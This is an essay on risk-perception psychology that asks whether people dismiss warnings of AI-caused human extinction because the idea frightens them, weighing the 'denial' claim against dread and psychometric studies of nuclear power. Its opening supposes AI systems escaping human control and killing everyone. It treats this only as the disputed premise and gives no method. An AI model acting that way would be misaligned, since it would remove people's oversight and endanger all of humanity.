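# Dread, feeling and the perception of catastrophic risk: do people reject AI extinction because it frightens them?

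## The claim that people reject AI extinction because it frightens them

Risk perception is the branch of psychology that studies how people judge dangers and why their judgements so often differ from accident statistics. For fifty years, its researchers have asked people about dangers such as nuclear power, pesticides and air travel. A newer danger is that artificial intelligence (AI) systems more capable than humans could escape our control and kill everyone. Some of those who warn of this danger make the denial claim, which is that many listeners don't believe them because the warning is frightening, and people protect themselves from frightening ideas by rejecting them.

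Risk research seems to count against this claim. In that field, a hazard is any activity, technology or event that can cause harm, and its perceived risk is how risky people say it is. People give high risk ratings to the hazards they dread, nuclear power above all, so it would be odd if dread made them disbelieve in AI extinction.

The dispute reached a wide audience in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. His post drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, backed him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic. The Indian Express' *AI can kill humanity in a decade?*, an editorial on the same news, said most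 people were wondering what the fuss was about. Neither description is based on a survey, and the number of views doesn't show whether people were alarmed or amused.

### Who makes the claim

The plainest popular statement of this claim is *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, a web page by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development. (Existential risk means the danger of extinction or of some comparably permanent ruin.) PauseAI says most people first respond to the subject with ridicule, denial and disbelief. It describes denial as a coping mechanism to which people are especially prone when the bad news concerns their own death. It also argues that two rival explanations of the warnings, that AI companies are trying to attract funding and that the people who are worried belong to a cult, appeal mainly because they are comforting.

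A. Nobody, a pseudonymous essayist on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes much further. Readers had responded to an earlier essay on extinction with jokes, avoidance or a flat "Yeah, I read it", and the essayist concludes that people reject "the emotional consequences of the logic" rather than the logic itself. The essayist also classes personal attacks, which have not happened yet, as a defence mechanism.

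Some writers make the claim more carefully. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, written for campaigners, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) infer from terror management theory that most of the public will probably dismiss a blunt extinction message. This psychological theory holds that reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, compares humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes, but Clark says that with AI the creatures are real, and that many people "desperately want to believe" they are only clothes. In the same talk he says that the public is already anxious about AI, which fits poorly with the idea of a public that wants to believe there is no danger.

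The idea is much older than the technology. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing discussed the objections he expected to the claim that machines can think. One, which he called "heads in the sand", was that the consequences would be too dreadful, so "let us hope and believe that they cannot do so." He remarked that few people put it so openly, but he thought it affected most of those who consider the matter at all. He expected it to be strongest in intellectuals, who value the power of thinking and base their belief in human superiority on it. He thought the argument was too slight to need refuting and that consolation would be more appropriate.

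Turing's objectors dread a loss of rank rather than death. Similarly, Louis Rosenberg, who runs an AI company, argues in VentureBeat's *AI denial is becoming an enterprise risk* that people now believe AI progress is faltering because they are in the first stage of grief at the prospect of losing "cognitive supremacy". A person could accept all of that and still find extinction far-fetched, so his essay, though related, does not support the claim that people reject AI extinction because it frightens them.

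In *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, Bender (2026), a computational linguist and prominent critic of the AI industry, replies to a similar essay by Rosenberg. She objects that the word "denialism" portrays critics as afraid, under-informed or wishful so that nobody has to engage with them. She says the critics have heard the premises and reject them.

### Two arguments, step by step

The denial claim has three premises and a conclusion:

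1. The scenario of extinction by AI frightens people who hear it.
2. Fright gives them a motive to disbelieve it, since disbelief brings relief.
3. The motive changes what they believe.
4. Their disbelief is therefore no evidence that AI is safe.

PauseAI's account of fear casts doubt on premise 1. The group writes that fear often sets in only after someone has thought about the subject for a long time, and that a superintelligent machine does not trigger any of the fears we evolved, such as fear of heights or of large animals with sharp teeth. If so, the ridicule and disbelief come before the fear, so the fear cannot have caused them. A defender of the premise could answer that people sense where a thought is leading and stop before they feel much. That is possible, but it makes the claim harder to test, because a questionnaire that asks people how afraid they are would miss a fear they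 had avoided.

Premise 3 matters most. Motivated disbelief means rejecting a claim because believing it would be unpleasant, rather than because the evidence is weak. Having a motive to disbelieve something doesn't guarantee disbelief. People with variable-rate mortgages have a motive to disbelieve that interest rates will rise, but many expect a rise anyway.

The conclusion that people reject AI extinction because it frightens them uses psychology to make what philosophers call a debunking argument, which holds that a belief is unreliable because of what caused it. The argument works only if the same person, with the same information but less fear, would have believed in the risk. It fails if the person had ordinary reasons for doubt that would have been enough without fear, even if the fear was real.

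The best-documented individual case shows how hard it is to separate fear from evidence as reasons for dismissing the risk. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, describes how he changed his mind in 2023. He had read the argument for existential risk years earlier, in a preprint of a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and had understood it without digesting what it meant for him. He writes that human nature leads people to brush such thoughts aside or find comfort in reassuring arguments "rather than face the full horror of such possibilities." This seems to be a first-hand account of denial, but he also gives the reasons he had at the time. The systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that it was hard to feel a threat, and human-level AI seemed decades to centuries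 away. The performance of ChatGPT and then GPT-4 changed his mind, and he then put human-level AI at 5 to 20 years away, with 90 percent confidence. Fear may have delayed this change, but his recollection cannot show by how much.

In *Facing AI extinction* (2023), written for *New Scientist* after ten years in the field, another AI researcher gives a cultural and historical explanation for colleagues' dismissal of the risk, in which fear plays no part. Several cycles of hype had come to nothing, so by 2012 most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded. When outsiders raised the question again, the researchers assumed they were ignorant and dismissed their worries as science fiction.

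The reply from risk perception, the risk-research objection, can take the same form:

1. People dread hazards that are catastrophic, unfamiliar and outside their control.
2. They rate the hazards they dread as riskier than other hazards.
3. Extinction by AI would be catastrophic, unfamiliar and outside their control.
4. Fear of it should therefore raise belief in it, and disbelief must have some other cause.

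James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, takes roughly this view of AI. He told Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity*, a *New York Times* article, that people neither understand AI nor feel in control of it, "so it generates huge social concern." But concern is different from belief, and the objection moves from one to the other between its second and fourth lines. Someone can rate nuclear power as very risky because a meltdown would be terrible, while thinking a meltdown improbable. The comparison with nuclear power is also limited because nobody who rates it doubts that reactors exist, whereas the dispute over AI is largely about whether the dangerous thing will ever exist. Asking people to rate its risk on a scale assumes that it will.

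### A general version and a selective one

People who make the denial claim rarely say how far it reaches. In the general version, people tend to deny frightening claims. Trippenbach and colleagues come close to this when they suggest that much of the population may be constitutionally incapable of engaging with the message of existential risk. In the selective version, which is much more modest, some people deny this particular outcome under certain conditions, for instance when belief would condemn their life's work or when they see nothing they could do about it. If Bengio's essay supports either version, it supports the selective one, because he was pained by the thought that he himself had contributed to something destructive, and most people outside AI research have no such stake.

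The objection from risk research applies directly to the general version of the claim, that people deny whatever frightens them. If they did, they would dismiss the danger of nuclear accidents, but they do the opposite. Even the campaigners allow an exception. Trippenbach and colleagues note that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, did move public opinion. They attribute this to experience, since audiences had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. This explanation adds a condition to the general claim, bringing it closer to the narrower one that people deny only some of the things that frighten them.

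The selective version is compatible with every nuclear rating ever collected, because it implies only that a few people deny this particular hazard, not that people deny all dreaded hazards. But a claim about "some people under certain conditions" predicts almost nothing until somebody specifies the people and the conditions, preferably before looking at the data. Bengio's form predicts that people who build AI systems should doubt the risk more than equally informed people who do not. That difference could also arise because anyone who thought the work might kill everybody had a good reason never to take it up.

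### What a study would have to show

Three hypotheses are in play about what fear does to belief in a catastrophe.

The denial claim is that fear lowers belief in AI extinction, but another claim is that fear raises it. The second claim draws on research into affect, the quick feeling that something is good or bad, which is usually milder than an emotion such as fear. People often judge how risky something is by how they feel about it, which psychologists call the affect heuristic. Those who think warnings of AI extinction are overblown can use this heuristic to argue that fear has inflated the belief of the people who issue them.

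The remaining hypothesis is that disbelievers feel too little fear for it to matter. In *Why Doesn’t the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, the investment writer Wiggins (2026) argues that most people would hold off on a new kind of nuclear power that was cheap and abundant but had a 10 percent chance of killing all human life within fifty years. Comparable estimates for AI have become part of ordinary debate without a similar reaction, and he suggests that the danger lacks the salience and emotional pull of the risks people do respond to. The Indian Express gives another reason for the calm, which is that doomsday has become familiar after nuclear weapons and climate change. People who believe in the danger can also have a weak emotional response to it. In the interview *Psychology of AI doomers and AI optimists*, one speaker observes that even people who accept the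 danger and feel anxious about it lack a proper emotional response, and the other suggests that AI safety attracts people who are very good at compartmentalising.

The hypotheses differ in what they lead one to expect:

| Hypothesis | How afraid disbelievers are | What happens to belief if the same scenario becomes more frightening |
|---|---|---|
| Fear lowers belief | Afraid, or avoiding a thought that would make them so | It falls |
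| Fear raises belief | Less afraid than believers | It rises |
| Too little fear to matter | Barely afraid | Open, since fear is not what explains their disbelief |

If a survey finds only that people who believe AI could cause extinction are more afraid than people who don't, it is weak evidence on whether fear causes disbelief, because the belief may cause the fear. A more informative test is an experiment that changes how frightening a scenario feels without changing the evidence for it.

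Researchers can also use "reaction to risk" to mean any of four things: how risky people say a hazard is, how probable they think the harm is, how much they worry, and what they do. Only the probability estimate bears directly on belief, and the other three can differ widely from it. PauseAI points out that a 1 percent chance of losing all 8 billion people alive has the same expected death toll as the certain death of 80 million (0.01 × 8 billion). Someone who accepts that reasoning could rate AI as the riskiest technology and still be 99 percent sure that it won't kill everyone.

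Public concern about AI does not always come with a belief that catastrophe is likely, or with action. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60 percent of people say that loss-of-control scenarios concern them, and other surveys in which the public considers an AI catastrophe unlikely. Mass mobilisation has not followed. When they tested messages on 1,063 respondents, existential risk did worse than every other theme in all demographic groups. They read this pattern as confirming the psychological barriers they describe, including fear of death. The support for that reading is weak, because the test measured how well messages mobilise people, and someone who fully believes the warning but sees nothing to be done would also fail to act. The 60 percent who report concern also do not seem to have dismissed the subject.

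How much should any such finding move someone? A finding counts against a hypothesis only if it is less expected when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Bayes' rule makes this exact. For a hypothesis H and a finding E,

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)].

The left side is the odds on H after the finding, and the first bracket is the odds before it. The second bracket determines how much the finding changes the odds. To use invented numbers, suppose high risk ratings for nuclear power had a 10 percent chance of occurring if the general version of the denial claim were true, and an 80 percent chance if it were false. Someone who began at even odds should drop to odds of 1 to 8, a probability of about 11 percent. For the selective version, the chances might be 75 and 80 percent, and the same person should drop only from 50 percent to about 48.

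The same rule shows the weakness in A. Nobody's essay. If jokes, silence, bland agreement and personal attacks all count as signs of denial, the essayist would have expected to see one of them whatever readers were thinking, even if they simply found the argument unconvincing. These reactions are therefore not evidence for denial over any other explanation.

It also shows what follows if the denial claim is right. Suppose fright would make a certain person disbelieve in AI extinction whether or not AI is dangerous. Her disbelief is then equally likely either way, so the second bracket equals 1 and the odds don't change. The denial claim is right that her doubt is no evidence of safety, but it is no evidence of danger either. In *Is AI optimism just hope and handwaving*, a newsletter writer who put the chance of extinction at 42 percent looked for grounds for optimism and decided that most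 dismissals of the risk came down to individual psychology. The writer did not raise the estimate, and had no reason to. The only person who should revise upwards is someone who had earlier lowered their estimate out of respect for the doubters, and who now has to undo that reduction.

Each side can try to discredit the other's view by pointing to the motives behind it. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction by AI a story that the industry has imposed, and Axios reports that many people took Hubinger's statement for fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market flotation. PauseAI regards that suspicion as a comfort, but the people who hold it can question PauseAI's motives in turn. In Mind Matters (2026), an opinion writer grants that people play down frightening realities all the time, but objects when Rosenberg moves from that habit to "denialism", because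 the word means rejecting established facts and a forecast of extinction is not yet an established fact.

People also give reasons for rejecting AI extinction, and these can be assessed on their merits. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz says that predictions are "wishful", shaped by what the forecaster wants, but her own doubt about AI extinction rests on how widely the forecasts differ. One group of forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe that kills most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5 percent, while a different study's estimate for extinction by the end of this century was 0.38 percent. She concludes that forecasters are clueless. However, the two figures cover different outcomes and different periods, so they disagree less than they seem to, and forecasters' cluelessness would be a poor reason to feel confident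 that we are safe. These replies to her argument would be just as good or bad if she were terrified. Similarly, Turing suspected in 1950 that the theological objection to thinking machines was popular because people wanted humans to be superior, but he still answered it in theological terms.

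## How people rate dreaded hazards such as nuclear power

The risk-research objection relies on questionnaire studies that grew out of a practical problem. Most technologies kill some people, so governments have to decide how much danger to accept in exchange for the benefits. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to answer this using accident statistics, assuming that society had already found a good balance by trial and error. According to Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Starr concluded that the risk people accept rises with the cube of the benefit, so they accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. He also concluded that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary hazards, such as food preservatives, that provide the same benefit.

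Starr's method needed many assumptions, and a group of psychologists in Oregon preferred to ask people directly. For *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues gave a long questionnaire to members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and to their husbands. Later work on dread and risk mostly follows that questionnaire's design.

### The questionnaire

*What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the study with a new sample and almost the same instructions, so its instructions show what the participants had to do.

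All participants judged the same 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, smoking, vaccinations, handguns, surgery and nuclear power. One group judged only the risks and another only the benefits. The risk group had to consider the risk of dying, including less obvious deaths such as those of miners who dig coal for power stations, and ignore the benefits. They ranked the items from least to most risky, gave the least risky a 10, and scored the others against it with no upper limit, so a 20 meant twice as risky.

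These scores have no unit. The highest average risk rating in 1978 was 250, which is 25 times the score of the item a participant rated least risky. Converting that rating into a chance of dying would require knowing what chance the participant had in mind for the least risky item.

In the next part, both groups said whether each activity's present risk was acceptable, too high, or lower than it needed to be. People who thought it too high said how many times safer the activity would have to become. The researchers divided the risk rating by this number to get an acceptable level of risk. In the 2013 data, for example, motor vehicles had a risk rating of 50 and participants wanted them to be 7.9 times safer, so the acceptable level was 50 ÷ 7.9, or about 6.3.

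Finally, everyone rated all 30 activities on nine scales from 1 to 7. The most relevant here is the dread scale, on which they rated whether a risk is one "that people have learned to live with and can think about reasonably calmly" or one "that people have great dread for—on the level of a gut reaction". Because the wording refers to what "people" dread, the ratings may not reflect the respondents' own feelings.

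The table lists the nine scales, with the scores that Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants gave to nuclear power and to the average activity.

| Scale | 1 means | 7 means | Nuclear power | Average of all 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | voluntary | involuntary | 5.08 | 2.85 |
| Timing of death or injury | immediate | delayed | 4.39 | 3.59 |
| Knowledge among those exposed | known precisely | not known | 3.59 | 2.99 |
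| Knowledge in science | known precisely | not known | 2.47 | 2.40 |
| Personal control | uncontrollable | controllable | 2.19 | 4.32 |
| Newness | new | old | 3.73 | 5.33 |
| Deaths at one time | one person | large numbers | 5.97 | 3.19 |
| Dread | common, calm | great dread | 5.28 | 2.84 |
| Severity of a mishap | certain not to be fatal | certain to be fatal | 5.71 | 4.16 |

Nuclear power had the highest score of the 30 for dread, involuntariness and fatality, and the lowest for control.

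### From nine scales to two factors

Nine scores for each of 30 activities are hard to take in, and many of them overlap. For instance, activities that people consider involuntary also tend to seem uncontrollable. The researchers therefore used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a small number of underlying scores that can approximately reproduce the original ones.

They begin by averaging the participants' answers, which gives a table with 30 rows, one for each activity, and nine columns, one for each scale. If two columns always rose and fell together, one number could replace both. With two factors, the approximation is

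z(i, j) ≈ a(j) × F₁(i) + b(j) × F₂(i).

Here z(i, j) is the score of activity i on scale j, in standard deviations from that scale's average. F₁(i) and F₂(i) are the activity's scores on the two factors, and the loadings a(j) and b(j) are the correlations between scale j and each factor. Since the method makes the factors uncorrelated, the squares of a scale's two loadings add up to the share of its variation that the factors account for. In 2013 the dread scale had loadings of 0.90 and −0.20, so the two factors accounted for 0.81 + 0.04 = 0.85, or 85 percent, of the variation in dread ratings between activities.

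Two factors accounted for about 80 percent of the variation across all nine scales in 1978 and 84 percent in 2013. Researchers now call them dread risk and unknown risk. Dread risk groups hazards that are uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal, dreaded and unfairly distributed, with some people bearing the danger while others get the benefit. Unknown risk groups hazards that are new, unobservable, delayed in their effects and poorly understood. The division was less clean in 1978, when the dread scale loaded 0.67 on one factor and 0.60 on the other. The 1978 paper called the factors "technological risk" and "severity".

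Dread risk is easy to confuse with the dread rating, which is the answer to a single question about gut reactions. A hazard's score on the dread risk factor also depends on how many people raters believe it could kill and how little control they believe those people have. These beliefs need not involve any emotion.

*Perception of Risk* (Slovic, 1987), an article in *Science*, presents the best-known result of this method, a map of 81 hazards based on ratings of 18 characteristics. Dread risk increases from left to right and unknown risk from bottom to top. Earlier work by Slovic and his colleagues gives examples from each corner of such a map. Nuclear reactors, radioactive waste and DNA technology are both dreaded and unknown. Nerve gas, dams and commercial aviation are dreaded but well known. Microwave ovens and antibiotics are unknown but not dreaded, and bicycles and power mowers are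 neither.

The microwave oven counts against the first premise of the risk-research objection, that unfamiliarity helps make people dread a hazard. On the map, unfamiliarity belongs mainly to a separate factor from dread. The novelty of AI is therefore little reason to expect people to dread it, but its power to kill everyone and the difficulty of controlling it are reasons to expect dread.

The second premise, that people rate dreaded hazards as riskier, has much better support. Slovic and colleagues found that a hazard's position on the map predicts lay people's risk ratings quite well, and that dread risk matters most. The higher a hazard scores on dread risk, the riskier people say it is, the more they want the risk reduced, and the more they favour strict regulation. Across hazards, perceived risk and the wish to reduce it were correlated at 0.81. These results come from ratings averaged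 over many people, and the correlations were much weaker when the researchers compared individuals' ratings of a single hazard.

People can strongly favor regulating a hazard without expecting a disaster. Someone who puts the yearly chance of a reactor disaster at 1 in 100,000 can still want very strict rules, for the same reason that people insure their houses against fires they don't expect.

Where hazards fall on the map also depends on what people are asked. When Johnson and Tversky asked people how similar pairs of hazards were, without supplying any characteristics to rate, the hazards fell into different groups. People grouped homicide with war and terrorism, although it was rated very differently from them on the supplied characteristics. Slovic and colleagues also report Johnson and Tversky's suggestion that much of the debate over reactors might come from reactors' resemblance to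 nuclear weapons. If so, dread ratings for reactors could partly reflect what people think of nuclear weapons.

### The same questions in 2013

Fox-Glassman and Weber tested whether these patterns had lasted. In August 2013 they recruited 83 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and removed eight who were clearly not reading the instructions. Of the 75 who remained, 33 rated risks and 42 rated benefits. The sample was more varied than the League members and their husbands, though it also leaned left.

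The order of the 30 activities had hardly changed. The rank correlation with 1978, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship, was 0.83 for risk and 0.91 for benefit. Nuclear power now ranked second in risk, with a rating of 64, behind handguns at 77. It was still the most dreaded item on the list, but it had fallen from an extreme position on unknown risk to tenth of the 30. As in 1978, people rated the activities they considered risky as neither more nor less beneficial than the rest.

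Higher scores on the dread factor still went with higher risk ratings, while higher scores on the unknown risk factor went with lower ratings, to about the same degree. Together, the two factors accounted for about 60 percent of the differences in rated risk.

The link with dread also had large exceptions. Commercial aviation ranked second on the dread factor, but its risk rating of 34 was slightly below the average of 35. Smoking and motor vehicles had below-average dread ratings, yet people gave them risk ratings of 56 and 50. Participants probably also had ordinary deaths in mind when they gave these ratings, because smoking and driving kill many people one or a few at a time.

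In the 1978 study, dread and severity were the only two of the nine scales that correlated significantly with perceived risk. Both still correlated strongly with it in 2013, but neither contributed significantly once Fox-Glassman and Weber entered all nine scales into one statistical model. In that model, risk ratings were higher for hazards that were involuntary, new and well known to the people exposed. They were also higher for hazards that people could control, the opposite of what one would expect from the risk-research objection.

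It would be a mistake to read much into this model.

Dread correlated with severity (0.75), catastrophic potential (0.68) and control (−0.70), and 30 activities are too few to separate the effects of nine scales that overlap so much. Fox-Glassman and Weber themselves point out that people usually take on many of the riskiest items knowingly, such as handguns, smoking and fire fighting.

The link between perceived risk and the wish for more safety also disappeared. In 1978, the riskier people thought an activity was, the more they wanted its risk reduced, with correlations of 0.75 in one group and 0.66 in the other. In 2013 the correlations were 0.25 and 0.19, too small to distinguish from zero. Participants rated handguns as the riskiest item but on average considered their risk about acceptable, while the group that had rated risks wanted skiing to be 12 times safer. These answers suggest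 that the question confused people, and participants agreed with each other less on it than on the risk ratings. The result weakens the claim that dread leads people to demand regulation, but the sample of 75 is too small to overturn it.

### Highest in risk, lowest in expected deaths

None of this shows what people thought would happen. In a later study, the Oregon group came closer to finding out by asking some of the same people to estimate numbers of deaths.

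*Rating the Risks* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1979) compared how four groups ranked 30 activities by risk: members of the League of Women Voters, college students, members of a business and professional association called the Active Club, and experts on risk. League members and students ranked nuclear power first, the Active Club ranked it eighth, and the experts ranked it twentieth. The experts thought electric power, surgery, swimming and X-rays were riskier than the lay groups did.

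The experts seemed to use "risk" to mean deaths per year. Their ratings correlated at 0.92 with the best available estimates of annual deaths, compared with 0.62 for League members, 0.56 for the Active Club and 0.50 for students. Lay people may also have meant deaths per year but not known the figures. To check, the researchers asked League members and students how many people each activity would kill in the United States in an average year.

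Both groups gave nuclear power the lowest estimate of deaths in an average year among all 30 activities. The people who ranked it as the greatest risk expected it to kill fewer people than bicycles, power mowers or food colouring.

The researchers then asked how many times more deaths there would be if the next year were particularly disastrous. This number, called the disaster multiplier, was small for most activities but typically about 100 for nuclear power. Bicycles, for example, would cause about as many deaths in a terrible year as in an ordinary one. Multiplying a person's estimate for an average year by their multiplier gives the number of deaths they expected in a disastrous year. For example, someone who expected 50 deaths in an average year and chose a multiplier of 200 expected 10,000 in a disastrous one.

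Almost 40 percent of respondents expected nuclear power to cause more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year, and more than 25 percent expected 100,000 or more. *Rating the Risks* contrasts these figures with the Reactor Safety Study, a large official assessment published in 1975. That study estimated that the worst credible accident, in the worst weather and near the densest population, would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had about a 1 in 2,000,000 chance of happening in the following year.

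The official figure is a poor standard for judging the public because it leaves out later deaths, such as those from cancer, which respondents may have counted. A review committee also concluded that the study had understated its uncertainty by an unknown amount. *Rating the Risks* concludes that the number of people nuclear power might kill in a disaster accounts for much or all of the gap between its high risk rating and its expected deaths.

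The multiplier doesn't show how likely respondents thought a disaster was, because the question assumed a disastrous year. The average-year estimate doesn't settle it either, since "average" has two possible meanings. For example, a hypothetical respondent might expect 20 deaths in an average year and 100,000 in a disastrous one. If 20 is her average over all years, including the disastrous ones, she must think the yearly chance of such a disaster is at most 20 in 100,000, or 1 in 5,000, which comes to about 1 percent over 50 years. If she means 20 deaths in a year without a disaster, she could think the yearly chance is 1 in a million or 1 in 10.

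The ratings therefore do not show that dread makes people think a catastrophe is likely, so the last step of the risk-research objection loses its main support. The ratings do not support the denial claim either. Reactors do kill few people in an ordinary year, so a low estimate of those deaths is not evidence that anyone was pushing away a frightening thought.

These ratings don't measure probability, and that omission matters more for extinction than for a reactor accident. Two people who agree on the chance of a reactor accident can still disagree about nuclear power because one imagines 1,000 deaths and the other 100,000. Extinction means that everyone dies, so people who disagree about whether AI will cause it are disagreeing about probability.

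### People who did expect a reactor disaster

Some people who dreaded nuclear power also thought a catastrophe was likely. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) report in *Facts vs. Fears* that opponents of nuclear power thought a serious accident was likely within their lifetime and could kill hundreds of thousands of people, or even millions. Opponents also expected such an accident to do irreparable damage to the environment over a vast area.

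This is the best early evidence for the objection, because it concerns belief as well as rated risk. It shows at least that people who dread a technological catastrophe can think it likely, contrary to the general version of the denial claim. If opponents' estimates were as low as the League members', they probably took an "average year" to mean a year without a disaster. Someone who sees an even chance of a disaster with 100,000 deaths in the next 50 years should expect an average of 1,000 deaths a year over that period (0.5 × 100,000 ÷ 50).

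But these people may have dreaded and opposed nuclear power because they already expected a disaster.

Slovic and colleagues offer another explanation, the availability heuristic, which means judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one study, they told students and League members that motor vehicle accidents killed about 50,000 Americans a year, then asked them to estimate the deaths from 40 other causes. People thought accidents killed as many people as diseases, although diseases killed about 15 times as many. They thought homicide killed about as many as stroke, although stroke killed about 11 times as many. Their errors closely followed what newspapers reported. After the researchers allowed for the true number of deaths, people's estimates correlated with the deaths reported in two newspapers at 0.89 and 0.85.

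Homicide is frightening as well as newsworthy, so this study can't separate fear from memory. But availability could make even a calm person think a disaster more likely. Slovic and colleagues imagine an engineer who tries to reassure an audience about nuclear waste by listing every way it might escape and explaining why each is improbable. The listeners may go home thinking they hadn't realised so many things could go wrong.

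In the 1970s, leading researchers publicly raised the possibility that recombinant DNA work, which combines genes from different organisms, might create dangerous new ones that could escape. Slovic and colleagues quote a commentator who said that scarier scenarios received more publicity, and that people in many discussions forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. This case is closer to AI extinction than nuclear power is, because nobody had yet seen the dangerous organism. One commentator's summary is weak evidence about what the public believed, but it describes people treating frightening possibilities as real rather than denying them.

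The Oregon group also came close to measuring how dread relates to judgements of probability. In 1979 a serious reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania caused no immediate deaths but did enormous damage to the nuclear industry. Slovic and colleagues suspected that people had taken it as a warning of worse accidents. For each of 30 activities, they asked 78 students to imagine an accident that killed one or two people, and to rate how much society would learn from it about the probability of similar or more destructive accidents.

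Students' ratings of how much a small accident would reveal about future ones had a correlation of 0.58 with dread risk and 0.71 with unknown risk. Taken separately, dread accounts for about 34 percent of the variation in the ratings and unknown risk for about 50 percent, so how poorly people understood a hazard mattered more than how much they dreaded it. It is sensible to learn more from accidents when a hazard is poorly understood, whether or not one is afraid of it. Millions of journeys have already shown how dangerous bicycles are, so one more fatal crash changes the estimate very little. A reactor accident in 1979 could change the estimate more because the record for reactors was much shorter.

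## What dread ratings measure, and whether they hold for individuals

People give high risk ratings to the hazards they describe as dreaded. It follows that fear doesn't produce disbelief only if dread ratings measure fear, the pattern in averages also holds for individuals, and the dread comes before the judgement of risk. All three assumptions are open to doubt.

### Whether dread is a feeling

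The original dread question asked how much "people" dread a risk, so someone who is calm about reactors but thinks the public is terrified of them should rate nuclear power 7, the highest score.

Lennart Sjöberg, a psychologist at the Stockholm School of Economics, rejects the standard account of dread. In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (2006), he argues that researchers have not measured dread properly and that it explains little anyway. The number of replications does not impress him because almost all of them used the same method, which he considers misleading. In an editorial from the same year, *Will the Real Meaning of Affect Please Stand Up?*, he argues that perceived risk depends mainly on how severe people think the consequences would be. He does not count judging that an accident would kill thousands as an emotion, though he grants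 that thinking about such an accident can produce one.

The label "dread" adds to the confusion. A Korean study of electromagnetic fields, *The Relationship between Risk Perception of Cell Phones and Objective Knowledge*, describes its dread factor as psychological fear, but the factor also covers familiarity, harm to future generations and how well science understands the risk.

Sjöberg also thinks the correlations are too small to support the claims others base on them. In a note to the editorial, he complains that Loewenstein and colleagues treat emotion as central to perceived risk on the basis of correlations of around 0.3, which leave about 90 percent of the variation unexplained.

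One reply is that single survey questions are noisy, and noise shrinks correlations. If two questions have reliabilities of r₁ and r₂ (the share of the variation in the answers that isn't random error), then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂).

If both questions had a reliability of 0.6, a figure invented for illustration, a true correlation of 0.5 would be measured as 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The true correlation would mean that emotion accounts for 25 percent of the variation in perceived risk, rather than the 9 percent implied by the measured one, but that is still far from making emotion the main cause.

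The effects of severity and fear are also hard to separate, because severity is one of the things that frighten people. Suppose the thought of 100,000 deaths frightens someone, and her fear raises her risk rating. A statistical model that includes her estimate of severity and a poor measure of her fear will probably attribute most of the increase to severity.

An experiment can get around this by changing the emotion while keeping the hazard the same. Griffiths (2015) tried to do this through question wording in *Judging dread*, a doctoral thesis at Edith Cowan University in Australia. He gave 1,838 people from 28 countries questionnaires about six hazards, with questions based on the characteristics that make up dread risk. Some respondents got an emotionally worded version and others a neutral one. If dread risk is mainly emotional, the emotional wording should have raised the scores throughout.

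It mostly affected two characteristics, personal control and voluntary choice. Respondents' estimates of severity did not change, and those estimates influenced their judgements of consequences much more than control and choice did. Griffiths concludes that dread risk is primarily an unemotional measure of severity, and that its emotional part is a separate factor related to control and choice.

This supports Sjöberg, but a loaded adjective in a questionnaire may not make people any more afraid. If it doesn't, their unchanged estimates are weak evidence of what real fear would do. In addition, Griffiths studied judgements of consequences, whereas the dispute over AI extinction is about probability.

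If Sjöberg and Griffiths are right, the high ratings for nuclear power are not evidence of how fear affects belief. Their view also doesn't rule out motivated disbelief. In another note to his editorial, Sjöberg mentions "very strong evidence for wishful thinking" in a survey about Sweden's membership of the European Union.

The complaint that the question asks about other people is the easiest to address, because researchers can reword it. Marris, Langford and O'Riordan (1996), in *Integrating sociological and psychological approaches to public perceptions of environmental risks*, asked residents of Norwich, England, whether the risks of each hazard were ones "that you have a great dread for". Respondents still tended to give higher risk ratings to the hazards they dreaded. The survey also addressed a more serious problem, that the early studies averaged everyone's answers before looking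 for patterns.

### How averages can mislead

Imagine that three people rate their dread of three hazards from 1 to 7 and then rate the risks from 0 to 100.

| | Hazard X: dread, risk | Hazard Y: dread, risk | Hazard Z: dread, risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1, 30 | 3, 60 | 5, 90 |
| Ben | 2, 20 | 4, 50 | 6, 80 |
| Cara | 3, 10 | 5, 40 | 7, 70 |
| Average | 2, 20 | 4, 50 | 6, 80 |

The averages in the bottom row lie on a straight line, with 15 extra points of risk for each extra point of dread, so their correlation is 1. Within each hazard, however, the correlation is −1. Cara dreads every hazard most and gives every one the lowest risk rating, while Anna dreads them least and gives the highest ratings. A researcher who saw only the averages could wrongly conclude that frightened people see more risk.

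Calculating a single correlation from all nine pairs of ratings doesn't reveal the problem either. It comes out at about 0.71, because the ratings differ more between hazards than between people. Inferring how individuals behave from figures for groups is known as the ecological fallacy.

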